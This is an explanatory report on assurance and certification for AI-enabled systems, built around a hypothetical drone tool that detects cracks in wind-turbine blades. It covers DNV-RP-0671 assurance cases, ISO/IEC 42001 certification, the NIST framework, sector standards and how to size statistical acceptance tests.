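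Suppose the assurance case is complete and the tool has worked for a year. After a drone brushes a blade on a windy day, the pilots decide to stay 12 metres away, where each pixel covers 1.5 millimetres. The camera supplier has not breached its guarantee, which applied only within 8 metres, and the developer's test results are still correct for the photographs used in the test. But the model now receives coarser photographs than those assumed in its contract, and nobody has evidence of how many cracks it misses in them. The pilots made a sensible safety decision and never touched the software, but the top claim is no longer supported.

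The tool may still find 96% of long cracks from 12 metres, but nobody knows whether it does, so the operator can no longer rely on the claim when deciding whether to run a turbine above the footpath. The contracts show where the support for the claim failed and how to restore it. The pilots can return to 8 metres, the supplier can provide a longer lens, or the developer can test the model on coarser photographs and write a new guarantee.

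### Probability and knowledge strength

The 4.94% figure comes from a very simple probabilistic model. DNV's recommended practice includes guidance on building such models, which show how uncertainty about components affects claims about the whole system. The figure is only as reliable as its inputs, and the figure alone does not show how the developer obtained them.

One input was the assumption that cracks are spread evenly. Suppose the missing 2% of each blade is a strip along the edge, where the drone's view is poor, and this strip contains 4% of the long cracks. The tool then misses up to 6.88% of them, even though every figure in the contract table is still correct. DNV uses the term "knowledge strength" for how well founded such inputs are. McGeorge and Glomsrud keep knowledge strength separate from the arithmetic. Engineers combine failure rates in a model of the system, and they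 use the argument to show whether people can depend on the resulting guarantee, including its stated uncertainty.

DNV staff and two university researchers later proposed a way of grading that knowledge. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, give every claim one of three values: true, false or uncertain. An assessor may call a basic claim true or false only if the evidence passes four tests:

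1. The evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, and somebody has actively looked for evidence against the claim.
2. Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for hidden bias and unstated assumptions.
3. It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified it.
4. The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

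If the evidence fails any of these tests, the claim is uncertain. The assessor may still treat the claim as an assumption if somebody can enforce it or would detect a breach in time to respond. The drone's distance from the blade is a good candidate for such an assumption, because the flight log records it and the software could reject photographs taken from too far away.

The values then pass up through the argument. A claim that needs several supporting claims is uncertain if one of them is uncertain and the others are true. Hafver and colleagues also add a rule for the justification of each step, meaning the reason why the supporting claims would establish the conclusion. If A is the value of the supporting argument and B the value of the justification, the conclusion C follows this rule:

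C = A if B is true; otherwise C is uncertain.

So even perfect test results leave a conclusion uncertain if nobody can show that the test was relevant to it.

The worked example is a machine-learning crack detector. Its top claim is that the detector works as well as experts who inspect a structure close up. The available evidence, which is assumed to be strong for this example, compares the detector with experts looking at the same photographs. The example then introduces a "defeater", a doubt that would undermine the argument if it were true: experts might find more cracks on the structure itself than in photographs of it. There is no strong evidence for or against this doubt in the example, so the top claim becomes uncertain as well.

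The same doubt could undermine the blade case. Suppose the blades in the developer's test have 100 long cracks, and people can see 90 of them in the photographs. If the model is scored against those people's marks, a model that finds 88 of those 90 cracks appears to miss 2 out of 90, or 2.2%, when it actually misses 12 out of 100. The developer's guarantee is about the cracks on the blade, so inspectors have to search the real blades without first being told where the photographs show damage.

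Hafver and colleagues had not tested their method on real cases when they published it. It appeared two years after the recommended practice, so a buyer cannot assume that an assessment under DNV-RP-0671 uses three-valued logic. However, McGeorge and Glomsrud say that the practice contains explicit requirements for the strength and objectivity of knowledge, and a buyer can ask to see how the assessor applied them.

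### Companion practices and the 2026 position paper

DNV-RP-0671 is the general document in a larger set. In October 2023, DNV announced nine new or updated practices covering data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins (DNV, 2023). They supply methods and evidence that an assurance module can refer to.

The camera supplier would use DNV's *Assurance of sensor systems* (2021), which describes how to assess a specific sensor system against technical requirements, including its data quality and how it handles failures. A new edition replaced the 2021 version in October 2023. For its training photographs, the model developer could use DNV's *Assurance of data quality management* (2023), which explains how to measure whether data meet the criteria for a given use. It does not give detailed checks for each kind of data, so the developer still has to decide what makes a crack photograph good enough.

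Another companion, DNV-RP-0665, deals with machine learning. Its subjects include data management, project control, robustness, fairness and human oversight, according to DNV's *AI training course*. A developer who relies on simulated photographs would add the practice on simulation models. If the operator used a digital twin of each turbine (a computer model updated to match the real one) to predict how fast a crack will grow, it might want the practice on digital twins. According to Oilfield Technology's *DNV GL launches recommended practice for digital twin quality assurance*, that practice helps users establish confidence in the twin's data and computational models.

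Several companion practices do cover organisations. The 2021 sensor practice has a section on the capabilities of whoever designs or runs the sensors, the data practice measures the organisation responsible for the data, and the machine-learning practice has requirements on organisational maturity. An operator that wants these assessments should name the companion practices in the contract, because DNV-RP-0671 alone does not include them.

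In March 2026 DNV published a position paper with the same title as the recommended practice. The announcement, DNV (2026), lists four foundations: a model of the entire system, a modular treatment of risk, structured arguments that link claims to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes. All four have counterparts in the 2023 practice. The outline in DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* shows the paper's own emphasis more clearly. It places risks at four levels (the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance) and combines assurance cases with MLOps, the tools and routines that engineers use to retrain, release and monitor models automatically. Combining them would let a new release of the blade model trigger a review of the claims that depend on it.

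The governance level is a useful addition because unclear responsibility can cause accidents even when each component works. In the blade case, the pilots changed the flying distance without asking who relied on it. But a position paper sets out a company's views, so a supplier cannot comply with it as it could with the requirements in the recommended practice.

### Can a structured argument hide weak evidence?

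A diagram of claims can look convincing even if one claim has almost no evidence behind it. The danger is greatest when an assessor expresses confidence in each claim as a number and combines the numbers. If 19 claims each have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is 90.5%. An operator who saw only the average could not tell that one claim was weak, even if it was the claim that the model can recognise cracks.

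Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument, most of them more elaborate than taking an average. The methods' proponents had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples with implausible results for nine of the methods, in many cases by altering the proponents' own example. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

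Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, argue that assessors should check the logic before they calculate anything. Every claim must first count as true on its own evidence, and reviewers must deal with every serious objection. A claim with 5% confidence would stop the assessment, so an average could not hide it. Assessors calculate confidence afterwards, for example to compare two sound arguments or to decide where more testing is worth the cost. The three-valued method goes further by avoiding numerical confidence, and one uncertain claim is enough to delay the conclusion.

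This reply deals with the arithmetic, but an assessor still has to recognise weak evidence. *Certus* (2025), a paper on a language for expressing confidence in such arguments, notes that even experts in the same field may weigh the same evidence differently. Words such as "uncontroversial" and "enough" in the knowledge-strength tests leave room for that disagreement. An assessor under pressure to finish could also relabel an uncertain claim as an assumption. The structure does at least show the operator which claim the assessor accepted and on what grounds, which gives another expert much more to dispute than a single overall score would.

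The extra detail adds work. According to *Certus*, one well-known numerical method needs four values for every basic claim and at least three for every step of the argument. Qualitative review also takes time, and McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that assurance cases in industry easily become cluttered. If the case is so long that the operator reads only the top page, they will miss weak evidence on page 60, just as they would if an average hid it.

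### Hazards that nobody has listed

An argument can also be sound at every step and still omit the cause of a failure. Suppose the operator repaints its blades with a flexible coating that bridges hairline cracks. The camera resolves 1 millimetre, the pilots keep the required distance, and the blades are dry fibreglass, but the cracks grow underneath the paint. None of the three contracts mentions coatings. The question about whether a guarantee could fail would expose the problem only if somebody thought of coatings.

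Rushby (2017) accepts that an assurance case cannot prove its claim, because our knowledge of the world and of the system is incomplete, even when we designed the system ourselves. It can at most give strong reasons to believe the claim.

Graydon and Holloway tested how one numerical method handled an incomplete list of hazards. In their example, the argument for a system's safety was that its makers had identified and eliminated every hazard on the list, with a separate claim that the list was complete. When they cut confidence in that claim from 85% to 0.01%, which meant the list was almost certainly incomplete, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

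Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the argument at 0.01% confidence, because nobody could accept the claim that the list is complete. For less extreme cases they multiply the two confidence values. With 90% confidence that the makers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85% that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. Confidence in safety therefore falls, as it should, when doubts about the list grow. The calculation does not help anyone choose the 85%, which people have to estimate by judging what they may have overlooked.

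DNV's researchers analyse the system to look for missing hazards before they write the contracts. For the ferry they used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. They considered what would happen if the motion planner gave no instruction, or ordered a speed that was too high or too low, and traced the possible causes to sensors, settings and other components. For the blade tool, analysts might start from "the planner postpones a repair" and ask what could make a dangerous blade look sound. An engineer who had worked with protective coatings could well think of paint.

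Contracts do not replace this expertise. McGeorge and Glomsrud say in their 2024 paper that contract-based design gives no insight into how a system behaves, and that specialists have to verify whether the contracts are complete. Modularity may encourage a false sense of security. One advertised benefit is reuse, which means engineers need not reassess a module if its assumptions have not changed. A new camera that sharpens edges could still meet the 1-millimetre guarantee, so the contract would allow the developer to keep its module without reassessing it. But the model might now mistake sharpened scratches for cracks. The reuse is valid only if the original assumptions covered everything about the pictures that affects the model's output, which is hard to establish for a program that learned from examples.

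### DNV's statements and independent evidence

Most descriptions of the practice come from DNV, which sells assurance services. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* says the company's investment arm also funds start-ups working on trust in AI. It claims, without citing a study, that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because people cannot trust them to scale safely. Operators have reason to treat such claims as advertising, though DNV's commercial interest does not make the method wrong.

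The researchers' papers are more informative because they include the reasoning and the limitations. In the ferry work, a team from DNV, the ferry-technology company Zeabuz and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wrote contracts for part of a real system, but this does not show that assessors find more of the dangerous faults when they use contracts. Testing that would require a comparison, such as giving the same blade tool with known defects to one group that uses contracts and one that does not, then counting the defects each group finds.

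DNV also mentions on its web page that the practice is in the British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, but DSIT states that inclusion is not an endorsement of the technique or the organisation. NASA's study is independent of DNV, but it predates the practice by seven years and concerns numerical confidence. It supports the DNV researchers' caution about such scores but does not show whether their alternative works better.

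## Standards that assess an organisation and standards that assess a system

A wind-farm operator who sees DNV's name in a developer's brochure cannot tell from the name alone whether DNV examined the blade tool or the company that developed it. An assessor who follows DNV-RP-0671 examines the tool. But DNV also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and its auditors then examine how the developer runs its business. The online sales page for the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), lists DNV among the accredited certifiers. A developer could truthfully say that it holds a DNV certificate even if nobody at DNV has tested the tool.

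### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation's policies and processes. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it, so the blade developer and the wind-farm operator could each hold a certificate. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, rather than "looking at the details of specific AI applications".

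The developer first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It identifies the people with a stake in its AI and the laws and contracts it has to comply with. Top management writes an AI policy, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities. The developer then draws up risk criteria, rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It uses them to assess its AI systems and decides what to do about the risks it finds. It also has to assess how those systems affect individuals and society. After that it monitors the results, audits itself, reports to management and corrects what went wrong.

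Much of the practical work is choosing "controls", which are measures that maintain or change a risk. For example, a rule that a second engineer must approve every new version of the vision model is a control. An annex to the standard lists reference controls, but the company can leave some out and add its own. It writes a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

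The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 include testing. A table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which matches NIST's AI framework to the final draft of the standard, lists one control for verification and validation and another for monitoring systems in operation. A certified developer has therefore probably tested its models in some way. But the developer sets its own risk criteria, so it decides how many missed cracks are too many. The standard's definition of a control also includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, a second engineer might approve every version without opening the test report.

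In March 2026 the European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. In *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001's general approach to good governance from EN 18286, a separate standard on the quality management that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

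### How a company gets the certificate

ISO leaves certification to outside firms. IEC (2025) classes certification as third-party conformity assessment, meaning the certifier is neither the company nor its customer. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for these certifiers. Its first edition, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces requirements from both standards clause by clause.

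The first audit has two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the developer's documents to learn how its management system should work and whether the developer is ready for a full audit. In the second, they check whether the developer has put the system into practice and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. They look only at samples, and must include a disclaimer about this in their report.

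Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major failure to meet the standard, and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor failure, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. The certifier then returns at least once a year, and the company has to renew the certificate after three years.

A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out their internal audits. Each auditor needs 24 hours of training and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. An audit team leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information-security audits can count instead during a transition period of up to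 two years. An operator may therefore want to ask how many AI audits the team leader has done.

If the developer refuses to show its source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can audit properly without them, and postpone the audit if it cannot. Auditors may therefore see technical material, but none of the required methods involves running the model on new photographs.

### Why the certificate gives no error rate

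Suppose the blade developer has an exemplary test procedure. Before each release, engineers run the model on photographs of at least 400 long cracks, a manager compares the share missed with the company's 3% limit, and both sign a report. The latest version missed 12 of 400, or exactly 3%. But all 400 cracks were on blades less than three years old. The operator's turbines have been outdoors for 15 years, and nobody at the developer knows that the model misses 20% of long cracks on their stained and pitted blades.

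An auditor who reads the report will find a procedure, a limit, a result within the limit and two signatures. A good auditor might also ask where the photographs came from, because audit teams must know about data quality and bias. If the developer's own procedure calls for representative photographs, the auditor could record a failure. But the auditor may not look at the blade tool at all. If the developer has 20 AI products and the auditor picks the records of three at random, the chance that the blade tool is among them is 15%.

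Certifiers must make this limit clear to customers. According to NABCB, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or suggest that the certifier has approved the product. According to the checklist, the audit also "is not a legal compliance audit". A developer that prints "ISO 42001 certified" on the drone's case misuses the certificate, and the operator can complain to the certifier.

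The operator should also check whether the scope on the certificate includes the blade tool. The scope has to identify the activities, products and services that the management system covers, and a developer that sells several products may have left this one out.

### When good processes make good systems likelier

Defenders of management standards reply, plausibly, that companies that plan their tests, record their failures and learn from them will usually build better products. But an operator can treat the certificate as evidence that a tool is good only if certified developers make a larger share of the good tools on the market than of the poor ones.

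Suppose 100 inspection tools are on sale, and 70 of them achieve the miss rate their makers state. If certified developers made 42 of the 70 good tools and 12 of the 30 poor ones, then 42 of their 54 tools are good. An operator who insists on a certified developer raises the chance of getting a good tool from 70% to 78%. If certified developers instead made 18 of the poor tools, 42 of their 60 tools are good, and insisting on a certified developer leaves the chance at 70%.

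Which case is closer to reality depends on what happens inside the companies. Their processes must include a step that could reveal the fault. The blade developer's process would have had one if it had required photographs of old blades. A bad result must also be able to stop a release, which it cannot do if a sales director can overrule the engineers. Finally, staff must follow the procedure during the roughly 50 weeks of the year when no auditor is present.

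Even if certified companies make better tools, certification may not be the cause. Careful developers may be more willing to apply for it. The certificate would then help the operator choose a supplier, but the standard would not have improved anyone's tool. To find out, researchers would need to measure error rates at the same companies before and after certification, and compare the change with that at similar companies that never applied. ISO/IEC 42006 dates only from July 2025, so researchers have had little time to collect such data on companies certified under it.

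Management processes have a clearer advantage after something has gone wrong. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible. Certifiers must also review complaints and may audit a company at short notice to investigate one. If a blade breaks because the model missed a crack, these rules come too late to prevent that break, but they make the developer more likely to change how it selects test photographs.

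An operator can still use the certificate in an assurance case, as circumstantial evidence about the people who built the model.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) deals with both the organisation and the system. Congress directed NIST to develop it as a voluntary framework. Its four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, are each divided into outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Govern covers policies, training and responsibilities, much like ISO/IEC 42001. Map covers a system's purpose and context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers decisions about the risks.

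Several outcomes in NIST's table apply directly to the blade model. The developer should measure performance and demonstrate it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". It should also show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply outside the conditions in which it developed the technology. Experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, should take part in regular assessments. Someone should then decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. A developer working towards these outcomes would have good reason to ask how old the operator's blades are.

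NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) does not set an acceptable miss rate, because each organisation determines its own risk tolerance. According to Modulos, an AI governance vendor, NIST does not certify organisations or products against the framework. A consultant can compare a developer's practices with it and write a useful report, but a "NIST AI RMF certificate" would only record the consultant's opinion. Some US state laws refer to the framework, but it remains guidance. An operator who wants a binding requirement can copy the framework's outcome about deployment conditions into the purchase contract.

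The contract should name the version, because NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these changes concerns how to measure a system's errors.

### Functional safety and machine learning

Engineers were assessing individual systems long before machine learning became common. Functional safety is the discipline of making sure that protective functions work when needed, for example that a light barrier stops a machine when someone reaches inside. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) explain that under standards such as IEC 61508, engineers estimate the risk if the function fails and convert it into a safety integrity level. They then look up in tables which measures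 the software team should apply at that level.

Those tables assume that people programmed the software in detail. A neural network learns from data and goes through different development steps, so many of the measures do not fit. Writing new tables for machine learning would not be enough, because the existing standards do not specify how effective the software measures must be. They give target failure rates only for random hardware faults.

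The targets would also be very hard for a learned model to meet. At the highest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many good practices. The blade developer's limit of 3% is 300 times the highest failure rate allowed at that level.

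Adler and Klaes make another criticism that applies well beyond functional safety. An auditor can check every document that a standard demands even if nobody has written down the argument that those documents make the product safe. For example, a system that uses an infrared camera to detect workers relies on the assumption that their clothes don't hide their body heat. A standard may require the developer to use a recognised technique for finding such assumptions, and an auditor can confirm that the developer used it. Neither has to ask whether the resulting list of assumptions is complete. Adler and Klaes therefore propose assurance cases, in which the developer has to write the argument down.

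The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, a set of provisional technical specifications, will cover functional safety and AI. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, showed the series as still under development in July 2026.

### Sector standards for vehicles and healthcare

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, especially vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition dates from March 2023. The developer has to write a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and an independent assessor has to review it. The standard contains long lists of topics that the case should address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of pedestrians. These lists help the developer find hazards it would otherwise miss, although they cannot include everything. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to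 propose one and defend it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must convert into one or withdraw within six years. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, shows that the data suit the task, tests the component and argues that its remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk.

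It builds on two older vehicle standards. ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers a system that performs inadequately even though no part has malfunctioned, such as a working camera whose software does not recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder. The blade model has this second kind of problem, because it works as its developers built it but misses cracks on old blades.

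BSI published BS 30440 in 2023 for AI products in healthcare. To meet it, a developer needs evidence of technical performance and clinical benefit, and evidence that the product fits safely into clinical work and produces fair outcomes. A program that finds tumours accurately could fail to meet the standard if doctors receive its results too late to act on them. For a system that detects blade damage in wind-farm photographs, the equivalent would be evidence that crews repair more damaged blades in time, which the developer cannot get from photographs alone. BS 30440 sets no single accuracy figure because it covers too many kinds of product.

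Publishers revise these documents, so a buyer should confirm the latest edition before naming one in a contract.

### The US defence framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, proposes an approach that is not limited to one kind of product. Every assurance case has the same top-level claim: within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

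This claim covers usefulness as well as safety. If vibration sensors stop the turbine before a cracked blade breaks, a safety assessor might accept a model that misses 20% of cracks. Under the defence framework, the model would still fail if finding those cracks was an intended outcome.

The developers begin by describing the need, the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. They divide the top claim into narrower ones and decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it. They then test the system, analyse the results, make improvements and test again until the people responsible accept the case. Once the system is in service, they monitor and reassess it according to a plan.

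The evidence can come from tests, experiments, surveys, audits, inspections or simulations, and developers can reuse existing reports. Kapusta and colleagues want all of it in one argument because separate offices can miss a danger that lies between their fields. In one example, a security team tests a system for known software flaws and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but neither notices that somebody could alter what the robot's sensors see and make it move dangerously.

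The framework sets no performance level, prescribes no test method and assigns no roles to assessors. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, so a weak case could pass if they were easily satisfied. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply the process.

### Which of them would catch the blade model?

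| Document | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | Who may assess | Performance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Policies, records, interviews | The company; for a certificate, an outside certifier | Left to the company |
| NIST framework | An organisation and its systems | The user's own measurements and documents | Anyone, but NIST issues no certificate | Left to the user |
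| UL 4600 | An autonomous product | A safety case | The developer and an independent assessor | Left to the developer to justify |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in a road vehicle | A safety argument, data analysis, tests | The manufacturer or a reviewer it appoints | Left to the manufacturer to justify |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Safety functions that involve AI | Under development in July 2026 | Under development | Under development |
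| BS 30440 | A healthcare product | Clinical and technical evidence | The supplier, the buyer or an outside auditor | Left to the supplier to justify |
| US defence framework | A defence system | An assurance case | Whoever the programme chooses | Left to the programme |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Any AI-enabled system | An assurance case | The parties or an outside assessor | Left to the parties |

None of the finished documents sets a maximum miss rate, so the blade model would not automatically fail under any of them. The developer would probably pass an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 because its paperwork is in order. Applying the NIST framework would reveal the problem only if the developer included blade age in the deployment conditions.

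An assurance case gives a reviewer a better chance of noticing that the test data doesn't match the operator's turbines. To infer from "the model missed 3% of cracks in the test" that "the model will miss no more than 3% on this wind farm", the developer has to claim that the blades in the test photographs resemble the operator's. A reviewer can ask for the age of every blade in the test set and see that the claim is false. A reviewer could do this under DNV-RP-0671 or the defence framework. UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and BS 30440 were not written for wind turbines, but an operator could use the same method from them. Under any of these documents, a reviewer who accepts the claim without looking at the photographs will pass the model.

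Certifying the product itself could one day give the operator more assurance than a certificate for the company. ISO notes that audits under ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes for certifying AI products. But ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing such schemes, was also still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. In the meantime, the purchase contract can require the developer to test the model, before the operator pays, on cracks that inspectors have measured on the wind farm's own 15-year-old blades.

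## Verifying performance before a system is used

Even if the purchase contract requires a test on the wind farm's own blades, the developer and the operator still have to agree how many cracks the test must include, what counts as a miss, and which result obliges the operator to pay. They should agree on this before the drone flies, because once the results are in, each company can see which reading of the contract suits it.

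### From intended purpose to pass or fail

Nobody can test "performs as intended" as it stands. The parties first have to make seven decisions, and each one can go wrong.

| Decision | For the blade tool | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Find cracks early enough for crews to repair them | The test counts cracks found, but repairs still come too late |
| Operating conditions | Fibreglass blades on land, dry daylight, drone within 8 metres | The list omits something important, such as the age of the blades |
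| Metric | Share of cracks at least 10 centimetres long that the tool misses | The developer reports overall accuracy, which hides the misses |
| Threshold | Fewer than 5% | The developer picks 5% because the model already achieves it |
| Confidence level | 95% | The test is so small that a poor tool passes by luck |
| Independent test data | Measured cracks on blades that played no part in training | The same crack appears in the training and the test photographs |
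| Acceptance decision | The operator pays if the tool passes the agreed test | Someone discards awkward results afterwards |

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to set the threshold for acceptable performance before testing, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The guide covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, but this advice suits any AI-enabled system. No formula produces the threshold, and if there is no obvious figure, IMDA recommends a comparison with human performance, similar products or an earlier version. For example, the operator of a tool that detects cracks in blades could have human inspectors examine the same blades and require the tool to miss no more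 cracks than they do.

IMDA also lets organisations change a threshold after the test if they can justify it, for instance because another safeguard has made errors less harmful. An operator should ask for that justification in writing, because a developer whose tool has just missed 6% of cracks has an incentive to raise the acceptable miss rate to 7%.

Problems with test data are harder to see. A drone takes several overlapping photographs of each crack in a blade. If the developer shuffles all the photographs and sets a fifth aside for testing, many cracks will appear in both the training and test sets, and the model may recognise a stain beside a crack from its training photographs. Engineers call this leakage. The technical specification TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) includes limits on leakage among the controls that keep results fair and representative. The developer should divide the data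 by blade, or better by wind farm, so that no test blade appears in the training data.

### How many cracks a test needs

Suppose the tool really misses 5% of long cracks. It then has a 95% chance of finding any one crack, and a chance of 0.95ⁿ of finding all of n independent cracks. The parties want a tool this poor to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

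The test therefore needs 59 cracks, and the tool must find all of them. A tool that misses 5% or more of cracks has less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how good the tool was likely to be before the test.

The parties can allow a few misses if they use more cracks. By the same reasoning, with the binomial distribution, they need 93 cracks to allow one miss or 124 to allow two.

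| Long cracks in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the tool misses 5% | If it misses 3% | If it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 17% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 23% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 28% | 87% |

All three tests protect the operator about equally well, but the smallest puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a tool that misses only 1% of cracks fails it almost half the time. A developer who is confident in the tool should be willing to pay for a larger test.

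The parties have to choose one row in advance. If they start with 59 cracks, extend the test to 93 after a miss and to 124 after another, a tool that misses 5% of cracks has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages. Testing several versions also makes it more likely that an inadequate tool passes. If the developer puts 14 versions through the 59-crack test, each on fresh cracks, and each version misses 5%, there is a 50% chance that at least one passes. ISO/IEC TS 4213's section on multiple comparisons includes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of passing such a tool by the number of attempts. Each of the 14 versions would then have to find 110 cracks without a miss.

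The same arithmetic applies to the developer's earlier test, in which the model missed 12 of 400 long cracks, or 3%, and a manager compared the result with a 3% limit. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 4.8%, so the test does not show that the model meets the limit. To show that with the same confidence, the model could miss at most 6 of 400 long cracks, or none in a test of 99.

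These figures assume that the cracks are independent. Cracks on one blade share the same paint, dirt and light, so a model that misses one is more likely to miss the others. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the required number of cracks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of cracks per blade and r measures how alike the results on one blade are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five cracks per blade and r at 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the test needs 107 cracks instead of 59. Several photographs of one crack add even less information than several cracks on one blade.

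Long cracks are also rare. If one photograph in 100 shows one, the operator needs about 5,900 photographs to collect 59 cracks, and inspectors have to examine the blades to establish where the cracks are. The parties could save money by seeking out damaged blades, which is a valid way to measure the miss rate provided the cracks resemble those that appear in service. But the easiest cracks to collect are the ones somebody has already noticed, and the model may also detect those more easily.

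Testing this way soon becomes impractical for claims about very rare failures. Supporting a claim of "fewer than one failure in 1,000" at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). It takes about 30,000 trials to support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, the highest failure rate that functional safety standards allow at their strictest level. If one photograph in 100 shows a crack, the blade developer would need three million photographs to collect 30,000 cracks.

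Specialists can miscalculate how many prompts are needed to catch a rare failure. In a guest column in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), a co-founder of Guardrails AI, a testing firm, writes that testers need about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,100. With 10,000 prompts, testers would have only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure. IMDA repeats the 10,000 figure in a footnote to its guide.

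### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

A tool that marks every photograph as cracked misses nothing, so the parties need a second metric for false alarms. ISO/IEC TS 4213 starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are cracked photographs that the model marks, and false negatives (FN) are cracked ones it misses. False positives (FP) are clean photographs that it marks, and true negatives (TN) are clean ones it leaves alone. The common metrics follow:

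- Recall, also called sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all photographs

The developer's miss rate is 1 minus recall, which is also called sensitivity. If a model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show a crack, it finds 95 cracks and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 photographs without cracks, so only 95 of its 1,085 alarms are correct, a precision of about 9%. Its accuracy is 90%, which is lower than the 99% that a program would score by never reporting a crack.

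Precision depends on how common cracks are in the test set. If the developer tests the same model on a set in which half the photographs show cracks, 90% of its alarms will be real. The brochure could truthfully print that figure even though the operator would find that ten out of eleven alarms were caused by shadows. A developer who has deliberately collected photographs of cracked blades therefore has to recalculate precision using the share of photographs that show cracks on an ordinary flight.

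Most models also let engineers choose how faint a mark has to be before the model ignores it. ISO/IEC describes two graphs that show the results at every setting. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the share of clean photographs that the model wrongly flags. The precision–recall curve plots recall against precision, and ISO/IEC considers it more suitable for unbalanced data. For example, if the blade model wrongly flags 10% of clean photographs, the error looks modest on the first graph, even though the model produces ten false alarms for every real crack.

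### Subgroups and changed conditions

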